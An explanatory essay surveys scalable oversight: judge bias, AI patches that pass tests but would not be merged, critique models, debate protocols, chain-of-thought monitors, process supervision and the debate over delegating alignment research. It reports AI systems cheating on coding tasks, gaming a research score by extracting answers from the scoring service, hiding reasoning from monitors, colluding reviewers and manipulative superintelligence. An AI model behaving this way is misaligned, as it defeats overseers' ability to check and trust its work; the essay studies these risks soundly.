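Correcting for a bias can also make a judge less accurate. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so a developer might adjust their scores to remove the effect of length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on Nectar, a collection of questions with seven ranked answers each, in which longer answers tend to rank higher. With the adjustment, the judge found 52% of the answers ranked in the top two, down from 58%. The adjustment helped only when length was unrelated to quality, and a developer who can't recognise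 quality may not know whether that is the case.

### Passing the tests and being merged

Software developers commonly use automatic tests as a quick and easy way to judge code. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, and they are responsible for the code afterwards. In studies from 2025 and 2026, METR compared the two kinds of judgement and found AI-written patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would not have merged.

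Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A maintainer may also reject a patch that passes its tests because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to change later. Such a patch isn't necessarily dangerous, and more work might make it fit to merge. But a developer who reports only the share of patches that pass will overstate how much finished work the system produces.

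The reasoning behind the label-saving theorem also applies to tests. Suppose 60 of every 100 patches pass, and maintainers would merge half of those and none of the others. The tests spare maintainers from reading the 40 that fail. But a developer estimating the share of mergeable patches still needs about 71% as many maintainer verdicts as without the tests, because a passing patch is as likely to be rejected as merged.

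A higher pass rate doesn't necessarily mean more usable work. If the next system passes 80 tests out of 100 instead of 60, but maintainers would still merge only 30 of its patches, they have 20 more patches to read for the same amount of usable work.

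## Giving the supervisor critiques, debate or visible reasoning

A maintainer who has more patches to read needs help finding the bad ones. An AI assistant could point out possible faults, two AIs could debate the patch in front of her, or the AI that wrote it could show her its reasoning. All three give her evidence she wouldn't get from checking the output alone, but also more claims to check.

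### Pointing to a fault

A critique is a claim that an output has a specific fault. For the patch with the shared cache, a critique could point the supervisor to the one quick test she probably wouldn't think of, using two accounts with the same display name. The test would also show her if the critique were wrong.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how much critiques help. They trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise the summaries. Paid labellers then listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. In some summaries, the writer had planted a fault that was hard to detect. Labellers found the planted fault 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, and took about as long either way.

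The labellers might have accepted any critique that sounded plausible, so the team had the writers of the misleading summaries judge the labellers' criticisms. The writers considered 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra criticisms were about as sound. But the assisted labellers still missed more than half of the planted faults, in a task that takes a person about ten minutes at most. Many of the extra criticisms also concerned minor points.

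### What a model can detect but not explain

A critic can help only with faults that it can put into words. To see how often this fails, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities. The model writes two answers to the same question, and the team compares three ways of choosing between them:

- G, for generation, is the average quality of an answer picked at random.
- D, for discrimination, is the average quality when the model picks the answer it thinks less likely to be flawed.
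- C, for critiquing, is the average quality when the model criticises both answers and a person rejects the one with the more serious valid criticism.

The differences between these are the gaps. In an invented example, 60% of answers picked at random are free of faults, compared with 72% of those the model picks and 66% of those picked with the help of critiques. The gap between generating and discriminating is 12 percentage points, and the gap between generating and critiquing is 6. The remaining gap, D − C, is also 6 points and measures how much better the model is at recognising a poor answer than at showing a person what is wrong with it.

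This last gap was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, and negative for addition and for exam questions about a text. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. But for summaries, the gap between what they could detect and what they could explain was about the same as in small models.

A system trying to get its patch accepted has a reason to withhold an explanation. But the gap appeared in these models even though they had only imitated human examples and had no training for approval. Some of the gap may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller often makes mistakes, without having noticed any particular mistake.

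The supervisor can still use a warning that comes without an explanation. If the model rates a patch as probably faulty but can't explain why, she can read that patch first or ask for a different one. She can't confirm the warning, though, so she has to rely on how often the model's earlier warnings were right.

### Critics that invent faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to critique short Python programs that ChatGPT had written. To get training examples with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones and describe each as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

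CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same programs. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial points, both much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the length of the list, but did not know which length would be best for training a system.

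When a supervisor uses a critique to decide whether to accept a patch, the best number of complaints depends partly on her time. If each complaint takes three minutes to check and she has twenty minutes for the patch, she can't get through a list of ten. She may then reject a good patch because of an invented bug, or begin to ignore the list. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they thought wrong found about as many problems as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. They still reported more invented problems than contractors who worked without it.

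In another test, CriticGPT examined ChatGPT answers that a labeller had rated as flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labellers disagreed as strongly only 6% of the time. Selection may explain some of this difference, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

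The programs were short and single-file. McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to explain, like the one in the shared cache example. AI reviewers that can search a whole codebase have since become common, but finding a subtle fault is not always easier than writing correct code. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and others in which models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

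### Critiques of critiques

If the supervisor can't tell whether a critique is right, she could ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging becomes easier with each level of critique. Two people answered a multiple-choice question and explained their reasoning. Two others compared these answers, wrote critiques and gave their own answers. A fifth person read all of this and decided on an answer.

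On school mathematics questions, people were right 66% of the time when they answered directly, 83% when they wrote a critique and 91% when they judged two critiques. Some improvement is expected because later participants could see the earlier participants' work. A majority vote among five direct answers, which takes about the same total effort, was right 82% of the time. On an English test, people who judged two critiques were right 61% of the time, compared with 56% for a vote among five direct answers and just under 61% for a vote among critiques. Each task had only 64 questions, so one question changes the score by 1.6 percentage points.

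In the more relevant experiment, AI models wrote everything except the final judgement. The participants could answer 44% of a set of harder mathematics questions themselves, while Qwen2.5-72B, the larger of the two models tested, answered 63%.

| What the person read | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| only the question | 44% | 34% |
| two answers by the model | 69% | 67% |
| the answers and two critiques | 70% | 64% |
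| the answers, the critiques and two critiques of those | 66% | 72% |

People did slightly better than the model after reading its answers, but further levels of critique made no consistent difference. The team had removed every question that a model always got wrong. Those questions would have been the most informative for a weaker supervisor, because a model that always makes the same mistake is unlikely to write a critique that exposes it.

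Models gained little from judging one another's critiques. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 56% of the time when it compared one right and one wrong answer, but only 1% of the time when both were wrong. It did about as well with critiques as without them. Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that models need specific training to judge critiques. In these tests, though, most of the difficulty lay in finding a mistake that both earlier answers shared, and another level of critique adds no new evidence about that mistake.

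### People who have already seen the answer

The supervisor usually knows what the system has proposed before she checks it, and this can influence how she reads the evidence. In two experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that an AI's answers were correct most of the time, but not always. The AI was right on three questions out of four.

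In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions before and after a conversation with the AI. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both options.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| people before talking to the AI | 55% |
| people after talking to the AI | 69% |
| people after reading both arguments and talking to the AI | 73% |
| the AI alone | 75% |

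Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75% without catching a single mistake, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a check. A check meant to block wrong answers should be judged by how accurate people are when the AI is wrong. In those cases, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others. The team had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

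In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists didn't help, as people with one were right 73% of the time and people without one 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

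After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks four statements and finds them correct may trust the conclusion even though the fifth is wrong. Similarly, the supervisor might confirm that the patch stops the duplicate messages, that the tests pass and that the documentation recommends caches, and become more confident in the patch without learning anything about who can read whose mail.

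Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, as often as the others, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer did harm, but the result is still a good reason to have a reviewer write down what she would test before reading the system's description of its patch.

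These results are less encouraging than those of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants overall may have done well by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

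### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to attack the other's answer.

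"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could not have thought of all this beforehand, but has to assess only one statement at a time. The debate follows a single line of argument instead of listing every argument for and against each place, on the assumption that strong debaters always pick the best available reply.

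The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is a question for experiments. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. A judge who checks one answer with its evidence can handle the problems in NP. With n statements, Alice's answer to a question q is right if

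∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

which means that she has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁ by Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H decides in her favour. If the number of statements may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the questions that can be settled in this way form the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP.

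A debate can reduce a long calculation, such as counting prime numbers, to a few short checks for the judge. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split her count, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits that too, and after about seven steps they reach a single number, such as 91, that she has wrongly counted as a prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 × 13, and Alice loses. If the count covered all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, nobody could check them one by one, but the debate would need only about 1,000 steps. The judge would add up a few counts at each step and test one number at the end.

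The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a mistake. Bob has to know the true counts to know which half to challenge, so he may need enormous computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original proposal relies on an honest debater who can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed debates in which the number of steps the honest side needs grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their debates also cover systems that make random choices.

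### Arguments with a fault that nobody can find

The prime example works because Bob can always tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recounts debates that Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano ran between people in 2020, mostly about simple physics questions with surprising answers. They found that a dishonest debater can build an argument with a wrong step that neither side can locate, a problem they called obfuscated arguments.

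For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She divides all its possible factors into a million ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. She is wrong only about the range that contains the smaller prime. Bob may be certain that the number isn't prime, because standard tests can establish this without finding a factor, but he can't tell which range to challenge. If he picks one at random, Alice will almost certainly be right about it, and he will lose.

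Here Bob could mention the test instead. For many real questions he would have no shortcut, only good reason to believe that a long argument contains an error somewhere. An honest debater arguing that a real prime is prime could use the same million statements. So when the opponent can't refute an argument, the judge can't tell whether it is sound or has a flaw that was too hard to find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a change to the rules. One side, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to say which one is false. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

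In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the million claims a probability of 99.9999%. Each is very likely to be true, but together the estimates imply that about one is false, which is enough to undermine the argument. The protocol makes use of the difficulty of finding the false claim, because if the prover can't find it either, she can't do much better by picking one claim rather than another.

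The guarantee requires an honest debater with computing power comparable to the opponent's and a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose an honest prover gives an argument with 100 steps, all true and all necessary. If an overcautious estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true, its estimates imply that about one step is wrong. The prover can dispute any single estimate, but would correct it by only one percentage point. A conclusion is more stable when several independent arguments support it. The stability requirement is a serious restriction in our example, because the claim that the patch exposes nobody's mail may depend on a long list of functions all being safe.

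A more modest option is to let the judge remain undecided. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has judges give probabilities, so they can report low confidence when a debate leaves them confused. In the worst case, they would decide only when one side has proved its point. A supervisor could likewise reject any patch whose safety remains unclear after the debate, although she would lose some good patches.

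### What judges gain from debate

Debate has worked best when the judge lacks information that the debaters can show. In the first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two AIs argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels shown, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to show, but could not lie about what was in them. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs this condition, since two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever sees the coin.

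Later experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could quote the story, so the judge could check at least part of what they said. In experiments of this kind in 2023 and 2024, with people and with models as debaters, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for one answer.

That comparison favours debate, because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In practice, a system recommends the answer it rates highest. Kenton and colleagues included this arrangement, called open consultancy, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which covered many tasks. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the results, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Judges did better with a debate when the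 stronger model was wrong, but worse when it was right.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the judge had not seen the text the question was about. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the whole question and lacked only the skill to answer it. A debater can show a supervisor the line of documentation she hasn't read, but if she can't understand why two processes never wait for each other, she may not be able to follow a debate about it either.

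Engels and colleagues modelled contests between guards and attackers, in which judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the better judges may have known more of the answers, since the questions didn't get harder. They also knew of no published test, as of 2025, in which any method of this kind had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. Debate may still be worthwhile for deciding which patches to accept. If it catches more of the system's mistakes but also rejects some good patches, the supervisor should often accept that trade when the stakes are high.

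### Reading the chain of thought

Critiques and debates add new text about an output, whereas the chain of thought already exists and may record what the system found while it worked. If the system wrote "two customers with the same display name would share an entry" while testing the cache, anyone who reads that line learns about the fault. Because the chain of thought can be long, developers usually have another model, called a monitor, read it and flag problems.

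In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared two kinds of monitor on a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. One monitor received only the model's actions and outputs. The other also received the model's chain of thought and caught considerably more of the cheating. The monitor was a weaker model than the one it checked, so this is one of the clearer cases of extra evidence helping a weaker supervisor. When the model openly writes that it will make the tests pass without solving the problem, the monitor can flag the cheating without understanding the program.

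In December 2025, OpenAI published a broader set of evaluations of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. Monitors again did better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

The advantage depends on the relevant thought appearing in the text. Suppose a system writes down 80% of the serious faults it notices, and the monitor recognises 90% of those when it reads them. The monitor then catches 72% of the faults the system noticed. If an ordinary output check would catch a tenth of the remainder, the two together catch about 75%. If the system wrote down only 40%, the same monitor and output check would together catch about 42%.

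In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A developer who had tested a monitor on an earlier model would therefore have to test it again on the new one, just as they would have to remeasure a gate's false-acceptance rate. Counting alarms would not be enough to detect the change, because the count falls both when a model behaves better and when less of its reasoning is visible. To distinguish the two, the developer needs test cases with known correct verdicts.

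Baker and colleagues also advised developers not to train a model directly against the monitor's verdicts on its reasoning, because this may make the reasoning less informative. The supervisor can still reject a patch when the monitor raises an alarm, but she gives up using the alarms as a training signal so that they remain more useful for screening patches.

### Approving one step at a time

In process supervision, the developer scores the steps of a task instead of its final result. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued for one version. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, explains and criticises it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. MONA, a later name for the idea, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

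The system first thinks without access to the internet or to people, then proposes one step, such as sending an email. Sometimes the supervisor stops it there and scores how sensible the step seems. The developer uses that score to train the system only on what it did since the previous step. If the supervisor doesn't stop it, the step goes ahead, and its consequences never affect the training.

Suppose a system happens to gain access it shouldn't have, and receives a higher score because the access helps it do its task. Ordinary training on results would reinforce the behaviour, and the system might do more of it each time. Scoring only proposals, before anyone acts on them, is meant to prevent this, because the later benefit can't increase the score.

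Byrnes's first reaction was that the name "process supervision" is misleading, because the supervisor sees a series of proposals but not the process that produced each one. She is still checking outputs, but many small ones instead of one large one. The system could think for five hours in a way nobody can follow and then propose an email, and this would still count as process supervision in Karnofsky's sense. The supervisor could approve the email and every other step without knowing what the system was aiming at.

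Karnofsky replies that the method can be useful without revealing the system's aims. It will teach the system to make its proposals look better than they are, but he doesn't think this tendency leads to a loss of control. He accepts that a system could still develop unintended goals, but considers this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results. Byrnes came to agree that the method solves the narrow problem. He still expects a capable system to form preferences about what happens after the next step, because predicting the supervisor's verdict requires expectations about the future. Under ordinary conditions those preferences would help it score well, so training would not remove them.

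He is more confident in a second objection, that the method would make systems far less useful. The supervisor has to judge a step without having done the work that led to it. In his example, a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its bolts. This may be an excellent question, but the supervisor would need to know a great deal about the design to pick it out from a million similar ones, and training won't favour it if she can't.

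Requests for information are especially hard for a supervisor to judge. Byrnes imagines a system that proposes spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The supervisor can't tell whether the system really is unsure, only whether she would be. In the patch example, a system that had begun to suspect the cache might propose comparing customers' display names. A supervisor who saw no connection with duplicate messages could score that step as a waste of time, which would train the system not to look for the fault she most needs it to find.

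She could investigate each step more thoroughly, with AI assistants if necessary, but Byrnes thinks this could eventually mean redoing much of the project. He warns that his view assumes future systems that learn somewhat like a human brain, and may not apply to language models. With language models, the loss may be small when each step is easy to assess on its own, such as a proposal to run a test or open a file.

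## Whether the outputs of a far more capable system can be checked

Steps such as running a test or opening a file are easy to assess because the supervisor knows what they will do. A system far more capable than any person might propose steps whose effects nobody can foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that checking such a system's outputs would not keep people safe if they used it for anything decisive.

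### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He thinks that if several developers can build AGI, one of them will eventually build an AGI that kills everyone, unless somebody uses an AI to stop them first. He calls an action powerful enough to stop them a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He offers this as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation.

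His case against relying on output checks has four steps:

1. People can't carry out a pivotal act now, or they wouldn't need an AI for it.
2. An AI's plan for one must therefore draw on things the AI has worked out and people don't know.
3. The plan takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't read its consequences off the plan.
4. People therefore can't establish that such a plan is safe before they carry it out.

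To illustrate the second step, Yudkowsky imagines showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. That person wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they don't know. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than a person in that domain. People couldn't understand even a human opponent's actions this well if the opponent were as intelligent as they are and trying to fool them. MIRI's revised version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, repeats these points unchanged.

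The thirteenth-century buyer could still have tested the machine by switching it on, which would have shown that it cooled the air, but not what the refrigerant would do if it leaked. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and chemists first warned in 1974 that these gases could damage the ozone layer. There was still time to replace them, but Yudkowsky is worried about an action that would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

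### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, shares much of this outlook. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently take control from people, and that probably no scoring method is safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise as hard as it can. He disagrees about checking, but mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them.

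He considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Aligned AI systems (those that do what people intend) could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. He expects AI to be useful for proposing and criticising research ideas well before it is catastrophically dangerous. If so, the valuable outputs could be thousands of ordinary research results, each of which a person could check, though people might not have time to check them all.

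Yudkowsky responds to such proposals by arguing that modest, safe uses of AI won't stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous system a few months later. This part of the dispute depends at least as much on politics and timing as on checking. For example, a convincing demonstration of the danger might persuade governments to act.

Christiano also doubts that a useful AI has to understand the world in ways people don't. It might know much the same things but work faster and more cheaply. He expects early systems to handle large projects by combining many smaller tasks, each with quick feedback. Ten thousand copies of a model might design a factory in a week using only calculations that an engineer could follow.

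He grants that this may not last. An AI could tamper with sensors using facts or ways of reasoning so unfamiliar that people wouldn't recognise the tampering, however long they studied its plan. It may also be unavoidable that AI systems understand things people don't, even if those systems try to help. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will have done enough useful work by then.

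Christiano appeals to experience in research and development on the question of whether people can foresee a plan's consequences. He thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. That experience is good evidence about ordinary research, despite exceptions such as the program that may never halt. But engineers approve a new aircraft only after testing its parts and building prototypes as well as reading its design, and a test pilot flies the plane before any passengers do. People can't rehearse an irreversible act this way. The engineers' experience also comes mostly from checking the work of colleagues who weren't trying to hide anything. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for a single irreversible action by a possibly hostile system than for research that people can test before relying on it.

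A system might persuade a supervisor to make a mistake even if she can follow its plan. Yudkowsky thinks the human mind is another domain that people understand poorly, and expects a superintelligence to manipulate it by methods we wouldn't recognise. Christiano thinks AI could surpass people at research and at persuasion around the same time, in either order. He leans slightly towards research coming first, because developers will train systems for it, give them tools for it and have many copies work on it together.

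AI reviewers could help the supervisor, but Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced ones might collude with the system they review. He imagines an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checking the designs of one that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any reviewer that approves its design. The deal requires each AI to verify the other's commitments, which he says AIs of human-level intelligence couldn't do.

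Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on a reviewer's goals. They can keep training until they find a reviewer that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, and a reviewer that kept quiet would score badly. For this to work, someone must be able to tell which objections are compelling, and the reviewer must not behave differently when the stakes are real.

### A client who can't judge the work

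Much of this dispute is about AI-produced research on how to align AI systems more capable than today's. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth describes a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't convince the client that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, and that their own ignorance would limit the results more than any shortcoming of the AI.

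Wentworth gives an example of a failure that nobody detects. Someone asks a language model whether people will like the results of a plan it has just suggested, and the model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague examines the model's internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with what would actually happen. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler, but he thinks many would also go unnoticed, and people can't fix a problem by trying again if they don't know it exists.

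In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Jonathan Paulson objects that the argument proves too much, because people all the time successfully delegate work they couldn't do themselves. His example is Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, who couldn't have designed an iPhone alone. Wentworth replies that what matters is whether a manager could have done any individual piece of the work, and he guesses that Steve Jobs, Cook's predecessor, basically could. When the manager couldn't, he thinks delegation usually succeeds because the product is fairly standard and other experts notice bad work. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

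Another commenter points out that some results are easy to recognise without the skill that produced them. President Kennedy could have promised $500 million to whoever landed astronauts on the Moon and brought them back, even if he didn't know how to build a rocket. Louis XV of France had plenty of money but couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because doctors in his time had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked. Wentworth roughly accepts this account, and the two agree that alignment research has no such test yet.

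Checking a product can be easier than producing it and still be hard, because some properties are not easy to check. In a later debate on the same question, Wentworth gave the example of a chair. A buyer can tell at once that it is comfortable, but she may not notice that it makes her hold her neck at an awkward angle at her desk. Her neck hurts hours later, and she may not realise why. His critics answered that she is still much better off buying a chair than making one.

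Even if a method for aligning a very powerful system is easier to check than to invent, the people who rely on it may not be able to check it well enough. Someone buying a chair can reasonably risk a hidden fault that gives them a sore neck, because the chair can be replaced and they avoid having to learn carpentry. If the alignment method has a comparable hidden fault, the people who rely on it may not get to replace it.

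The debate also turned to cryptography, where people have long had to recognise secure ciphers without being able to prove them secure. One participant thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. If alignment is similar, learning to check proposals may be most of the work, and a client who hasn't learned how will find almost any proposal convincing.

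Wentworth therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to learn more about the problem themselves. He thinks even a partial understanding will help them catch more mistakes, so they don't have to become complete experts first. A critical review of his post finds some hope in delegation if people take one step at a time, reflect on each proposal and guard against deception, but notes that nobody yet knows how to build strong enough safeguards. The reviewer also worries that a reckless company would consult its AI and then carry out a reckless plan.

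### Leike's case for delegation

Jan Leike has been one of the main advocates of delegating alignment research to AI. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed building a system that helps people develop better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. A year later, he and Ilya Sutskever led a team at OpenAI that gave itself four years to align superintelligence. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem.

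The plan depends on people being able to recognise good research. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He grants that checking is sometimes harder than producing, as when telling whether a signature is genuine is harder than signing one's own name.

Peer review gives some support to the claim that checking research is easier than doing it, because a paper may take a year to write and a few hours to review. But reviewers can be wrong, and many published findings in psychology later failed to replicate, including some that other researchers had built on for years. A reader of Leike's proposal objects that if developers select research because it looks promising to a reviewer, they also select whatever fools the reviewer. This risk is greater with an AI trained on thousands of reviewers'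 verdicts than with a human psychologist.

Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Gradual progress gives people more chances to notice when a method stops working, as long as the failures are visible and not yet catastrophic.

### Judging research by how it was produced

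Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined in 2025 what it would take to delegate this research safely. He distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader could judge a string theory textbook by working through the equations, or by finding out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both.

His notion of process includes not only logs and chains of thought but also how developers trained an AI, what its internal activity reveals and how it behaves on tasks where people can check the results. The aim is to predict how the AI will behave on tasks they can't check. For example, people know from experience that a trusted colleague who hands them a proof is probably trying to get it right. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they need to check its outputs more thoroughly. A deceptive AI could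 also behave well whenever it expected someone to check.

Carlsmith writes about AIs roughly as good as the best human researchers, not superintelligence. He argues that if people could have solved the alignment problem by themselves, they would have had to be able to recognise a solution. They should therefore have a reasonable chance of judging research of similar quality from an AI, at least if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. He divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

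| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | a precise score | making a model better at predicting text |
| Normal science | experiments, predictions and formal proofs | testing whether a training method reduces deception |
| Conceptual research | thinking and arguing | deciding whether an overall safety strategy is sound |

He expects people to evaluate normal science fairly well, because they have a good record of reaching agreement in fields such as physics and biology. An experiment can contradict a persuasive theory. Companies also have strong economic reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in other sciences. He worries more about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers often disagree for centuries.

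*Can we safely automate alignment research* explains that the categories describe how people can evaluate research, not what skills it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but astronomers could test its predictions. An argument that a safety strategy will still work on systems ten times more capable may take less insight and yet have no such test.

Carlsmith therefore suggests delegating experimental alignment research to AIs first. They could test thousands of ways of checking answers or detecting deception, and people could then use the best ones to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that getting that far requires no major conceptual advance. But someone would still have to decide from the combined evidence whether the AIs were safe to rely on, and he accepts that this judgement is partly conceptual.

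### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment on the kind of research that is easiest to evaluate. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score, taken from the original work by Burns and colleagues, was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

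The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Each one proposed ideas, ran experiments in its own sandbox and shared its findings with the others. They did much better when the team gave each agent a different direction to explore.

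The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they were free to invent new methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, whereas the researchers adapted existing methods. Still, the agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems that they had not used to develop it. A second method worked on the mathematics problems but not on the programming ones.

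The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one.
- On programming problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary.
- They trained with many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring service.

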